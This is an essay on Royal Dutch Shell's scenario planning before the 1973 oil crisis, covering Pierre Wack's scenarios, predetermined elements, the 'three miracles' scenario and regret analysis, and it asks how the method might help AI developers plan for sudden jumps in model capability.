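# Shell's scenario planning as a model for AI developers facing sudden capability jumps

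## Shell's planning problem and the AI developers' problem

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for an uncertain future. An organisation works through several accounts of how the world around it might develop, rather than settling on one prediction, and checks its plans against each. Royal Dutch Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil group, began experimenting with the method in the late 1960s and used it to warn its managers of a coming oil shortage before the crisis of 1973. Shell's version then spread widely. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a US government report estimating that 85 per cent of the scenario studies it surveyed followed Shell's process or derived from it.

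Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a planning problem that looks broadly similar to Shell's. They plan around an expected rate of progress, and a new model can turn out far more capable than they planned for. The comparison is attractive because Shell's planners worked in a business that had grown smoothly for decades and was about to stop. Its obvious weakness is that Shell did not cause the oil crisis, whereas AI developers build the models whose capabilities surprise them.

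### Shell around 1965

An oil company has to commit its money long before it knows what the money will earn. Pierre Wack ran Shell's planning work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, and much of what outsiders know about the period comes from his own accounts. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, writes that a new oil facility typically takes five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, stress that most such investments are irreversible, so a shift in the market can leave a company with huge costs it cannot recover.

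For most of the postwar period, though, wrong forecasts did little harm. Oil demand had always grown faster than national income, so if a company built too early, demand caught up after a year or two of normal growth. Wack writes that Shell's management took this for granted. Planning therefore focused on logistics, and for ten years after the war the hard part was scheduling new tankers, depots, pipelines and refineries. From 1955 to 1965 finance got more attention, but mostly project by project.

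In 1965 Shell introduced a more ambitious system, the Unified Planning Machinery (UPM). It covered the whole chain from the oil in the ground to the filling station and looked six years ahead, with the first year planned in detail and the next five in outline. Wilkinson and Kupers describe it as a computer-driven system that Shell wanted in order to make its cash-flow planning more disciplined. Andersson's history of the Shell scenarios, *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), adds that UPM was a linear-programming model, but puts its forecasts at five years rather than six, possibly because it doesn't count the detailed first year.

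Linear programming finds the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements, such as delivering a given number of barrels, within limits such as tanker capacity. It does this very well when costs and limits simply add up. But it takes the requirements as given and does not test them. If the demand forecast is wrong, the computer finds the cheapest way to supply a market that will not exist. Wack complained that managers had unknowingly designed the system for a world of "more of the same". The planning horizon was also short. A refinery that Shell approved in the first year would open around the fifth, so the plan covered about a year of its working life.

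Shell was also an unusually loose organisation. Until 2005 it had two parent companies, one British and one Dutch, with headquarters in London and The Hague. A committee of managing directors ran it in place of a chief executive, and the national operating companies operated largely independently. Wilkinson and Kupers point out that decisions depended on consensus. That consensus rested on a view of the future that was hard to challenge because hardly anyone had spelled it out. Such a view is usually called the official future, meaning what an organisation's plans take for granted, often without stating it.

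Shell was hardly alone in having an official future. Wack reprints an early 1971 survey in which American executives expected inflation of nearly 4½ per cent a year through the decade and thought a recession worse than that of 1960–61 unlikely, but the decade turned out differently on both counts.

Wack concluded that better planning technique would not solve this. Managers choose among the options that make sense within their mental model of how the world works, which Wack called the manager's "microcosm". If that model stays the same, work on strategy produces the same options, so planners had to change the model before strategy could improve.

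### Where scenarios came from

The tool for changing the outlook came out of nuclear strategy. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Kahn spent time with film people near RAND's Californian offices. One of them, Leo Rosten, suggested the name "scenarios", according to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business. Kahn later directed the Hudson Institute, another think tank, and took the method to governments and then to large companies.

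Companies were ready for scenario planning by the end of the 1960s. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes corporate planners of that time who had lost faith in their own forecasts. The forecasts relied on recent figures for output, consumer spending and cash flow, which the planners thought could not reflect the social and political changes around them.

Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a similar practice in France at about the same time. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the Americans came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French cared more about what ought to happen. Shell's planners knew both schools but followed neither, and their main requirement was that a scenario be plausible.

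The work at Shell began small in 1965, when Jimmy Davidson, head of economics and planning for exploration and production, picked a company veteran, Ted Newland, to start an activity called Long-Term Studies. Newland remembered being given a little cubicle on the 18th floor of the London office and told to think about the future, with no real indication of what his superiors wanted. Davidson became Shell's first overall head of planning in 1967. Around 1971 he brought in Wack, a former magazine editor who had headed planning at Shell Française, to win the attention of the most senior executives.

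By then Newland and Wack had already worked with Kahn. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, both took part in a 1967 Hudson Institute exercise about the year 2000, which tested whether growth could continue forever. Shell's version described two worlds. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continued, no general shortage of raw materials appeared, and multinational companies dominated world trade. In the "world of internal contradictions", oil became a political matter, supply tightened, governments in the industrial countries intervened, and the big oil companies declined and disappeared, as the coal companies had.

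Wack describes a study looking ahead to the year 2000 that was similarly pessimistic. It concluded that expansion could not continue and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead. In 1971 it tried scenarios as an experiment while still using UPM. Two years later it recommended scenarios to the whole group and phased UPM out.

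Retellings have exaggerated the story. Fosbrook argues that business journalists and publishers gave Wack his reputation as a visionary, and calls the direct connection between the scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable. The evidence is stronger that the planners existed and that they distrusted the official future years before 1973.

### Scenarios, forecasts and who makes the future

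A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely something is to happen, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. A scenario is a coherent, plausible account of how the outside world might develop, and its writer does not claim that it will happen. For example, a couple about to take out a mortgage might imagine a year in which interest rates rise and one of them loses a job. They can work out whether they could keep the house without knowing how probable that year is.

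Wack accepted that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, but he objected that they fail when conditions change. He cited Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who reviewed the best-known American economic forecasters and found them quite successful for more than half of the period since 1970. They went badly wrong four times, each when the economy was turning or speeding up. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the US economy to grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

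The comparison is a little too favorable to scenarios. Critics can check a forecaster's number against what happened, but they can't show that a scenario was wrong, because planners never claimed it would come true. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom were economists at Shell, more or less accept this. They call accuracy secondary and judge scenarios by whether the planners have identified the forces at work and helped managers understand them. That aim is sensible but much harder to check than a predicted growth rate.

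Forecasts of AI progress are less reliable than forecasts of economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a large survey of experts, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Framing the question differently can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. The paper recommends using forecasts as defence planners use contingencies. These planners choose futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and prepare for them without waiting for agreement on the odds.

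Another distinction, between exogenous and endogenous uncertainty, matters more for AI than it did for oil. Uncertainty is exogenous when the planner's actions do not affect the outcome, as with tomorrow's rain, and endogenous when they do. A shopkeeper who wonders whether the shop across the road will cut its prices faces endogenous uncertainty, because the answer depends partly on whether she cuts hers first. She can influence her rival but not control him, and she may start a price war that neither of them wanted.

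Shell's planners treated the oil market as largely beyond the company's influence. This was roughly right, since no oil company could decide how much Saudi Arabia would pump. But Shell did have some influence. It produced about a tenth of the world's oil and gas before the crises of the 1970s, and it briefed the governments of the main consuming countries on what its planners expected. *Ghost in a Shell* goes further and argues that the company used scenarios to promote a future in which oil companies would prosper. Jeremy Bentham, who led Shell's scenario work at its fortieth anniversary, wrote that choices shape the future as much as economic, political and social uncertainties do.

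Shell still publishes scenarios. Its two latest sets, *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) and *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026), treat AI as a driver of energy demand, through economic growth and the electricity that data centres use. An energy company can reasonably treat AI as an outside force that it has little control over, but a company that trains the models cannot. A bare probability is of limited use to such a company. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance.

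### Capability jumps

A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is well above the earlier trend. People often express its size in months of normal progress gained at once. Suppose scores on a test have been rising by two points a month, and a new model comes out four months after its predecessor with a score 20 points higher. At the old rate, that gain would have taken ten months instead of four, so the size of the jump is six months.

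The figure is only as reliable as the test and the trend line. If models already score near the maximum on a test, it cannot show a jump, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often reach that point within two years of release.

Some capability jumps happen in one field while progress elsewhere stays on trend. A jump in cybersecurity is an obvious concern because the ability to find flaws in software is as useful to attackers as it is to the software's owners. A developer whose model suddenly improves at this may have a dangerous system with access rules and protections designed for a weaker one. The developer may also be slow to notice, because the model's average score across many tests would barely change. Sarma and colleagues suggest judging a new ability by whether it meaningfully alters existing risks, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

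Other jumps improve many capabilities at once, which strains the developer's shared resources. A developer's safety policy may set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Staff can prepare for each threshold in turn if models approach them one at a time, but a general jump may carry a model past several in a single training run. Teams that had expected to work in sequence then need the same testers, computers and managers in the same month.

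A jump in the speed of AI research makes the trend line steeper. If AI systems take over enough of the work of improving AI, every month from then on brings more progress than before. Suppose a developer expects its models to reach some threshold in twelve months and needs nine months to build the safeguard, which leaves three months to spare. If research doubles in speed and the work on the safeguard does not, the threshold arrives after six months and the safeguard is three months late, even though the people building it kept to their schedule. AI might speed up their work too, but how much is an open and important question. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI is accelerating AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

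Even a developer that isn't complacent can have Shell's planning problem. Its plan may allow for very rapid progress, but Shell's managers also counted on growth, and extending a steep trend still means assuming it will continue.

The first question is whether it would help AI developers to do as Shell did and change managers' picture of how progress might go before asking them what to do about it. The second is what happens to this approach when the planner is helping to make the future it is trying to picture. Shell's planners could tell their managers that an oil shortage was coming without making one much more likely, but an AI developer whose managers come to believe in a coming capability jump may hurry to get there first, and so bring it closer.

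## How Shell changed its managers' picture of the oil market

In 1971, Shell's planners were trying to write good scenarios. They tried to change how managers saw the world only after two rounds of scenarios had failed to change what most of the company did. Wack's own account is the fullest, and although historians dispute parts of it, other records support much of the sequence.

The outlook that the planners had to change was common outside Shell too. Nuno Luis Madureira, a historian writing in Bösch and Graf (2014), *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, describes a "rosy view" of oil among Western governments and businesses at the time. OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, seemed to be a weak cartel that had already won about as much as it could. In 1971 the big oil companies had signed agreements in Tehran and Tripoli that raised the exporters' income from each barrel,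 and some experts expected at least five years of calm in return. On this view, competition would then bring prices down again. Official estimates put the 1985 price of crude at $3 to $4.50 a barrel in 1971 dollars.

Shell's own price projections were also cautious. Michael Jefferson, who became the company's chief economist in January 1974, later reviewed its scenario books. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), he reports that a Shell paper from January 1971 included no oil price above $2.75 a barrel for 1975 or $3.50 for 1985.

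### The four scenarios of 1971

Wack had already been disappointed by scenarios in France. At Shell Française, he and his colleagues picked two open questions: how much natural gas would be available to compete with oil, and whether the French government would loosen rules that favoured national oil companies. Two answers to each question gave four scenarios. It would have taken nearly four times the work to develop them all in as much detail as a normal plan. The results were hardly worth the effort, because each scenario pointed to an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted and nothing in the exercise helped anyone choose between them.

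The London team's first set, in 1971, also had four scenarios. Scenario I was "surprise-free", and the planners took it almost unchanged from the existing planning system. In Scenario II, the governments of the oil-producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel when the Tehran agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975, which slowed economic growth and depressed demand for oil. In Scenario III, the world economy grew at half the rate of Scenario I. The planners modelled it on the recession of 1970–71 and added protective tariffs, economic nationalism and a growing taste for leisure. Weak demand kept the oil price down. In Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power took some of oil's market. Jefferson adds that total energy demand in Scenario IV was 22 per cent lower than in two of the others.

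By most textbook standards this was a good set, because it covered a wide range of futures and each scenario was internally consistent. But Wack found that presenting it to top management led to no strategic thinking or action. In *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, Turnbull (2022) draws on Wack's own papers and describes the same flat reaction to a presentation in June 1971, although he counts three scenarios rather than four.

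Shell's managers dealt with uncertainty all the time, although Wack thought many planners gave up on scenarios because they believed managers could not cope with it. The managers regularly had to decide whether to risk $5 million or $50 million looking for oil that might not be there. They based those decisions on geological theory, survey data and comparisons with similar rock elsewhere, and they had familiar ways of spreading the risk. The four scenarios gave them nothing comparable. A manager thinking about a new refinery could see that it would make money in Scenario I and might lose money in Scenario III, but he already knew that refineries do badly in a slump.

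Wack called these first-generation scenarios. They combine or quantify the obvious uncertainties and leave managers with no basis for judgement. He wanted decision scenarios, which change a manager's mental model and therefore the manager's decisions. He thought planners had to work through the crude versions first, because that was how they learned which parts of the system were connected. The 1971 work may have had more effect than he remembered. Jefferson traces Shell's costly 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business, to the expectation in the 1971 scenario book that higher oil prices would allow coal and nuclear power to expand.

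### Separating the predetermined from the uncertain

When the planners studied the uncertainties closely, they noticed that some of the developments they had treated as uncertain were already under way or almost certain, though their consequences had not yet appeared. Wack called these developments "predetermined elements".

He used a monsoon as an illustration. When heavy rain falls on the upper basin of the Ganges, floodwater reaches Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days. It reaches Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Someone in Benares who knows about the rain can predict the flood about a week ahead, because the water is already on its way.

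Even when a flood is certain to reach Benares, it may be impossible to know whether a particular embankment will hold. That question is a critical uncertainty if the answer would change what someone there should do. Wack thought planners should give predetermined elements and critical uncertainties equal attention, because there are seldom enough predetermined elements to support a single forecast. He also warned that mistakes about the future usually come from poor observation, such as misjudging the rainfall, rather than poor reasoning.

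Most of the change that Shell's planners could foresee in the oil market came from demand. For many years the consuming countries' imports had grown by about a million barrels a day each year, and then by about two million. The planners expected much larger annual increases by the mid-1970s because of causes already in place. American oil production had peaked. Production of American natural gas, which had met the growth in demand since then, stopped growing in 1972 because regulation held its price down. Forecasts of abundant nuclear power had discouraged investment in coal, but too few nuclear plants were running to fill the gap. Energy demand in the United States was rising by only 3 or 4 per cent a year, but the base was so large that this meant a lot of extra energy, and only imported oil could supply much of it. In Japan the economy was growing by 11 or 12 per cent a year and demand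 for oil by about 20 per cent.

The extra oil would have to come from the Middle East, mainly from the Gulf. Shell had already concluded in earlier studies that the industry would soon have almost no spare production capacity, and that only something close to a lasting worldwide depression could cut demand enough to avoid a sellers' market. It had also concluded that the Gulf countries would not let their production rise to the peak the demand figures implied.

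That last conclusion is less secure than the others because, unlike the path of floodwater, it depends on oil ministers, who can change their minds. To treat the producers' behaviour as predetermined, the planners needed a reason to think that governments with different interests would all end up holding back oil.

### Who had the oil and who could spend the money

The planners studied the main exporters one at a time and asked what each government would do if it followed its own interests. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years, then shrink for the next five as the industry pumped more oil than it found. The number of years Iran's oil would last at the current rate of production fell quickly in all four of the 1971 scenarios. A government in that position would stop trying to sell more barrels and try to get a higher price for each one. Wack said this had nothing to do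 with hostility to the West, and he thought Shell's planners would have done the same in Iran's place.

Saudi Arabia had a different reason to limit production. It had plenty of oil, but in every scenario except the low-growth one, it would soon earn more than its government could usefully spend. The companies' plans implied that the Saudis would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but the planners doubted that any Saudi government could justify doing so at home.

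They then sorted the exporters by the size of their reserves and by what Wack called absorptive capacity, a country's ability to spend its oil income productively.

| | Limited reserves | Ample reserves |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited capacity to spend oil income** | Libya, Qatar | Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi, Kuwait |
| **Ample capacity to spend oil income** | Algeria, Venezuela, Indonesia, Nigeria, Iraq, Iran | None |

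Nigeria, Iraq and Iran are hard to classify. Wack counted them among the countries that could use the money, but he also wrote that no nation had both ample reserves and ample capacity to absorb oil revenue, which implies that their reserves were limited. Iran's oil was not scarce in absolute terms, but production was depleting it quickly. *Ghost in a Shell* divides the countries differently and names Iran, along with Saudi Arabia, as a country that could not absorb its oil revenue at home. On either account, Iran had a reason to prefer higher prices to higher output.

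To meet the demand that Shell was planning for, some country had to have both a great deal of oil and a strong reason to sell it quickly, but that corner of the table was empty. The countries with enough oil had little use for more money. Wack's example of a country with a strong reason to sell was Indonesia, which had a large population and an enormous need for funds, but too little oil. If Indonesia had owned Saudi Arabia's reserves, demand might have gone on growing as it did in the surprise-free scenario.

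For a country in the second position, selling more oil meant exchanging it for money in a bank, which would lose value through inflation and currency devaluations. Ahmed Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, said in early 1972 that leaving crude in the ground was by far the more profitable choice.

Higher prices would make the problem worse, because governments could respond by selling less oil, whereas in most markets a higher price increases supply. For example, a government that can usefully spend $4 billion a year has to sell two billion barrels if it earns $2 on each, but only one billion if it earns $4. The income from any further barrels ends up abroad. Wack called this negative supply elasticity and expected it to last for at least some years. A shortage could therefore raise prices without bringing out the extra oil needed to end it.

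Some exporters were already holding back. Madureira, in Bösch and Graf, describes how Libya's new government ordered a series of cuts that reduced production from 3.7 million barrels a day in April 1970 to 2.9 million five months later. In Kuwait, two members of parliament alleged in February 1972 that the country had far less oil than the foreign companies reported. They were probably wrong, since a later official estimate supported the companies' figure, but the alarm they raised led to a law that froze production. Both countries are in the top row of the table. Their motives were mixed, and fear of exhausting or damaging the fields seems to have mattered at least as much as surplus cash. Still, they show that an exporter could choose to sell less, which many Western analysts thought none would dare to do.

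Shell's reasoning did not depend on secret information. James Akins, who ran the fuels and energy office at the US State Department, reached much the same conclusion from recent history and his own contacts in the Middle East. According to strategy+business, Wack and Newland believed that everyone in the oil industry knew the old arrangements were about to break down but nobody was prepared to do anything about it, in which case more information would not have helped much.

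### The 1972 scenarios and the three miracles

In September 1972 Wack presented a new set of scenarios to Shell's top management. According to Shell's fortieth-anniversary history, people who were there remembered an "enthralling three-hour performance". He drew the future as a river that forked into two streams, each of which split into three. Wack later thought the design clumsy. Six scenarios were far too many, and they had codes instead of names that would tell managers what drove each one.

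In the three A scenarios, oil supplies were disrupted when the Tehran agreement was renegotiated in 1975. The planners calculated that by about then most exporters would be pumping close to their technical limit, and others would not want to pump more. The scenarios differed in how the consuming countries responded. In A1 they left the problem to private companies. In A2 their governments intervened with measures such as subsidies and limits on consumption. In A3 nobody found a solution in time, and an energy crisis followed. The planners still underestimated how severe a crisis could be. Jefferson reports that when they wrote up the scenarios in January 1973, the price in the crisis scenario rose to only $6.15 a barrel. The actual price reached about $11 within weeks of the outbreak of war that October.

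The planners thought an A future was the most likely outcome, but they knew how strange it would sound to managers. Wack summed up the usual view at Shell as exploring and drilling, building refineries, ordering tankers and expanding markets. A manager who held that view could listen to three scenarios about a shortage and still go on ordering tankers. So the planners built the B scenarios, in which the world had enough energy, to show what that would require.

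In scenario B1, about ten years of slow world economic growth kept oil demand low enough to match supply. This had seemed believable during the downturn of 1971, but by late 1972 a boom was starting. The planners also did not think voters and governments in the industrial countries would put up with the years of rising unemployment that B1 required.

In B2, the world muddled through. Exporters made concessions, and consuming countries had the foresight to cut their oil use at once. Wack admitted that the planners could not rationally justify B2. They included it because the worst does not always happen, and because it was useful for checking strategies designed for the A scenarios.

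In scenario B3, demand grew as everybody expected, and there was enough oil to meet it. This scenario came closest to what Shell's managers already believed. The planners called it the "three miracles" scenario because three extremely unlikely things had to happen at the same time.

By 1985, the industry would have to produce 24 million barrels a day in Saudi Arabia, nearly three times what the country was pumping just before the 1973 war. It would need another 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 per cent in each oil province, and the scenario required success in all of them. If there were just four provinces and the outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all four would be less than 1 per cent (0.3 to the fourth power). The real odds might be somewhat better, since better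 drilling technology could help everywhere at once, but they would still be poor.

The exporters would also have to agree to sell all this oil. Countries that could not spend the income would have to run down their only major resource to suit their customers, while inflation eroded the proceeds. Wack called the expectation that they would do this a kind of Western cultural imperialism, and wrote that even the most expansion-minded managers found it unconvincing.

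Finally, B3 depended on nothing going wrong. In earlier crises, somebody had always had spare capacity to make up for lost supplies. In B3 all capacity was in use, so the world would have to get through the period without a war in the Middle East, a natural disaster or even an unexpectedly strong year for the economy.

Shell's managers had never said they believed any of this, and most probably didn't. But they were approving refineries and tankers that would make money only if all of it came true. Once the planners wrote down these requirements, a manager who wanted to defend the usual plans had to say which of the three miracles he was counting on.

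This kind of argument is easy to abuse, because a planner who dislikes a view can always attach absurd conditions to it, and "three miracles" is a loaded name. The argument is fair if someone who held the view would agree that the conditions follow from it. B3 does fairly well on that test. The company already relied on the demand figures, and the odds of finding the oil came from Shell's exploration staff, whom its managers had good reason to trust. The planners had also considered the alternatives, since B1 dealt with weaker demand and B2 with better behaviour by everyone involved.

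The presentation got top management's attention, which Wack credited mostly to the B scenarios. Management decided to use scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to informally warn the governments of the main consuming countries.

### The setback

The planners next presented the scenarios to the second tier of management, who had not seen any before. These managers were used to planning sessions filled with forecasts and figures. The new meetings were unusually long and focused on the forces at work, and the managers seemed to like them. Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their current strategies against two of the A scenarios, with B2 as a check. The planners thought they had convinced a large share of the managers.

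According to Wack, his team found over the following months that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios and preparing for an A future. He does not explain how he arrived at the figure, so it is best read as an insider's estimate. Wack regarded the result as a failure, and the reaction shocked his team. Even if the figure is roughly right, it is hard to say how bad the result was, because persuading a third of a loose federation of companies to prepare for a disruption that nobody had yet felt might count as a success.

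Arie de Geus, a former director of planning at Shell, remembered less enthusiasm at first. In The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*, he recalls that managers were sceptical of the 1972 scenarios, and that the planners wondered how anyone could be given such insights and fail to see their value. The two recollections are compatible, since people can enjoy a presentation without believing it. De Geus and Wack both thought the problem was that the scenarios did not fit the managers' existing picture of the world.

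Wack's explanation was that the scenarios had not changed the mental models managers had built up from experience. When a manager's model matches the world, colleagues say he has good judgement. A talk about a coming shortage may give him a new fact without changing how he thinks the market works. For example, a marketing manager might have spent twenty years in a business where demand always catches up with capacity. He may accept that supplies will be tight in 1975 and still order more storage tanks, because in his experience any surplus disappears after a year or two.

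Whole companies can have such models too. During a sabbatical in Japan, Wack noticed that Nippon Steel and the French company Usinor saw the steel market differently. Their priorities and behavior also differed, and each acted rationally given what it believed. Wack concluded that a company's perception of its surroundings matters as much as its physical investments.

Until then the planners had tried to write scenarios that would not embarrass them when compared with later events. Now they wanted managers to question their own model of reality and change it where necessary. Wack compared this change to a company's move from selling, where it looks for buyers for an existing product, to marketing, where it starts with what buyers want. Likewise, the planners had to learn much more about their managers, including what worried them.

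The new aim was also harder to check. Outsiders can read a document and judge its quality, but they can infer a change in a manager's mental model only from what the manager does, and a manager may act for many reasons.

### The 1973 scenarios

By 1973 new analyses showed supply and demand so close together that the planners regarded the disruption as predetermined, where before they had treated it as one of two possible outcomes. They expected prices to rise rapidly during the 1970s and the exporters to hold back production for political reasons, although there was no real shortage of oil in the ground. The planners therefore made the disruption their new surprise-free scenario. The critical uncertainties were now when it would come, how far prices would rise and how everyone would react.

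Shell's planners kept the picture of the river but closed the branch containing the B scenarios. They ruled out B1 because the world economy was booming, and B3 because it still needed its three miracles. B2 required governments to act early, and talks with governments had persuaded the planners that none would. The only remaining course ran from the calm water of the traditional market, through rapids, to what Wack called a new habitat. He compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend.

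Jefferson traces the term "the Rapids" to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the oil crisis began. But the planners had already described a severe disruption in May 1973, in a 38-page report on the oil market and the world economy. They built the report around a single scenario that threatened the well-being of the industrial countries. Jefferson notes that they called this an extreme assumption, which is more cautious than Wack's "predetermined".

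In 1972 and early 1973, economic growth was stronger than at any time since the Korean War, so many executives did not want to slow the building of refineries and tankers. Telling them they were wrong would have repeated the mistake of 1972. Instead, the planners added two scenarios in which the familiar market continued for a while before the disruption came. They called these scenarios phantoms because they believed both were illusions. The planners could see only two things that might delay the disruption, and they ruled out both. One was the discovery of new reserves as large as the Middle East's in a region that could readily spend the money, and the other was the seizure of the exporting countries by their customers.

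The planners used two phantom scenarios to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a disruption that came late. One delayed the disruption by five years, the time Shell typically needed to bring a new facility into service, and the other by fifteen, the time it typically needed to pay off the facility's cost. With a five-year delay, a refinery approved in 1973 would open just as the market turned, so Shell would have missed very little by not building it. With a fifteen-year delay, the refinery would have had time to earn back much or all of its cost, and Shell would have given up a good investment. A manager who objected that the planners might be right about the shortage but wrong about the date could therefore see how much the date mattered.

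In the main scenario, the planners tried to give managers a working model of the new market as well as a warning. Besides the exporters' reasons for selling less as prices rose, it covered alternative fuels and accidents. Even a wartime-style crash programme could not deliver substitutes for oil before the 1980s. Coal and nuclear power could replace oil fairly easily in power stations and large industrial boilers, but exporters considered this low-value business and were happy to lose it. Replacing oil for heating meant turning coal into gas or electricity, which was expensive, and replacing it in transport would cost even more. Wack compared accidents, political or physical, to typhoons in the Philippines, where the weather is usually pleasant but people build strong roofs because they know another storm will come, though not when.

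The model also had to be useful in countries as different as Canada, Germany and Japan, so the planners described two pure types of government response, one relying on market forces and the other on state direction. No country would follow either type exactly, but a local manager could work out where his own government would fall between them. The planners expected West Germany to lean towards the market and France towards the state.

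The planners also told each group of managers what it stood to lose. They told the people who ran exploration and production that they were about to lose most of their concessions, the rights to extract oil on which their profits depended. They told refiners and marketers that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry. Both groups had heard the year before that a shortage was coming, but a problem for the whole world was easier to leave to somebody else than a threat to their own business.

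### Replacing one picture with another

Wack came to believe that the work starts from the future managers already expect. In a company like Shell, where that future was mostly unspoken, the planners first have to find it and write it down. He therefore thought the surprise-free scenario was essential, even though such a future rarely happens. Managers who recognise nothing in a set of scenarios are likely to feel threatened and reject them all.

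The planners then work out what the official future requires. Suppose a couple who run a restaurant expect their trade to keep growing by 10 per cent a year. If a friend tells them that growth might slow down, they will just nod. They will think harder if the friend works out that in six years they would have to serve about 77 per cent more meals, from a kitchen that is already full on Friday nights. This calculation starts from their own expectation rather than a prediction by the friend, and it lets them see the problem for themselves.

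Wack insisted that destroying the old picture was only part of the job and that managers had to build the new one themselves. The planners were to supply good materials and connect what was happening outside to what already worried the managers. He called this connection a bridge, and admitted that in later years the team built several that nobody crossed, because the scenarios did not respond to the managers' deepest concerns. Wilkinson and Kupers quote him making the same point by comparing the work to feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to go in front of the fish but close enough for it to reach.

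It is unclear how much freedom the managers had. Turnbull describes a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, France, before the September 1972 presentation, where Wack and Newland planned to frustrate senior executives for four or five days until the tension broke and they accepted the logic of the scenarios. Turnbull compares this to the methods of a cult. Newland himself described a planner as "trying to manipulate people into being open-minded". Shell's planners seem to have been willing not only to help managers see what their plans assumed, but also to wear them down until they agreed.

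The procedure also includes no check that the new picture is better than the old one, so a skilled presenter could use it to talk a company out of a sound view of its market. Shell's protection against this was the research behind the scenarios, especially the country-by-country study of who had oil and who could spend the revenue. Managers could inspect and dispute that research before they decided what to believe.

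## How Shell moved from a changed outlook to strategy

A manager who accepts that an oil shortage is coming still has to decide whether to build a refinery. Popular accounts of Shell tend to skip such decisions and go straight from the planners' warning to the crisis. But people across the company made different decisions in response to much the same warning.

### One outlook, many strategies

Shell would lose most of its concessions, so its exploration and production business would need new relationships with the producing countries. Wack does not say what kind, but a company that no longer holds the rights to an oilfield might still run it for a fee or sign a long-term contract to buy the oil.

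Refining and marketing could no longer count on growing demand to use up spare capacity quickly. If a company has 10 per cent more refining capacity than it needs, the surplus lasts less than a year and a half when demand grows by 7 per cent a year, but nearly ten years when demand grows by 1 per cent. Building too much capacity used to be a nuisance, but now it could hurt profits for a decade.

The planners also concluded that Shell should leave more decisions to its national companies. Until then, most of these companies had followed the same basic strategy of equipping their refineries to convert more heavy oil into lighter, more valuable products than their competitors did. The energy shock would affect countries so differently that one strategy would no longer suit them all. Shell was already less centralised than the other big oil companies, and according to Wack it decentralised further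 and adjusted faster as a result. He gives no comparison with rivals to support the claim that it adjusted faster.

Shell built a common outlook but let its national companies choose their own strategies. Wack argued that strategies come from a view of the world, so companies that decide separately need to share one, or the result is "management anarchy". For example, a German and a French company might both expect a shortage. The German one thinks its government will let prices rise, so it invests in making more petrol from each barrel. The French one expects price controls and holds off. Headquarters can understand both strategies because each is a response to the same shortage under a different government. If one company planned for a shortage and the other for a glut, the group might order tankers in one country while selling them in another.

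A shared outlook is also risky, because if it is wrong, every company in the group is wrong at once. If the group had thirty different outlooks, at least one company would probably be right. This is one reason to share a set of scenarios rather than a single forecast.

The planners were particularly unsure when the oil shock would come, so they ran three simulations, in which it came before, during or after the next ordinary economic downturn. Wack says these led Shell to prepare for a far more serious decline than it would otherwise have expected.

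### Regret

To compare strategies when the future is unclear, a company can ask how much worse each one would do than the best choice it could have made. Decision theorists call this difference regret:

regret = best available result in a world − result of the chosen strategy in that world

Suppose a company orders a refinery just before a slump and loses $100 million. Without the refinery, it would have lost $20 million. Its regret is $80 million, because no available decision would have avoided the other $20 million.

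A company can also regret ordering nothing. The table adds a third strategy, building the refinery in two stages, and a world in which growth continues. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Strategy | Result if growth continues | Result in a slump | Regret if growth continues | Regret in a slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the whole refinery | +100 | −100 | 0 | 80 |
| Order nothing | +40 | −20 | 60 | 0 |
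| Build in two stages | +80 | −40 | 20 | 20 |

Building in stages is close to the best choice in both worlds, though it is not the best in either. A cautious company might choose it to minimize its largest possible regret. Shell's phantom scenarios dealt with the regret of holding back when growth continued.

The rule needs no probabilities, which suits scenario planning, but it gives an unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one. A planner who wanted to stop the refinery could do so by adding a severe enough slump to the table. The managers therefore have to agree on which scenarios are plausible before calculating regret.

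The usual alternative is to give each world a probability and choose the strategy with the best average result. In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, Kees van der Heijden objects that strategic questions are mostly about events that have never happened, and he calls probabilities for such events "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless". That is too strong, since someone who makes many such estimates can check whether the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. But a board deciding on one refinery may have nobody with such a track record.

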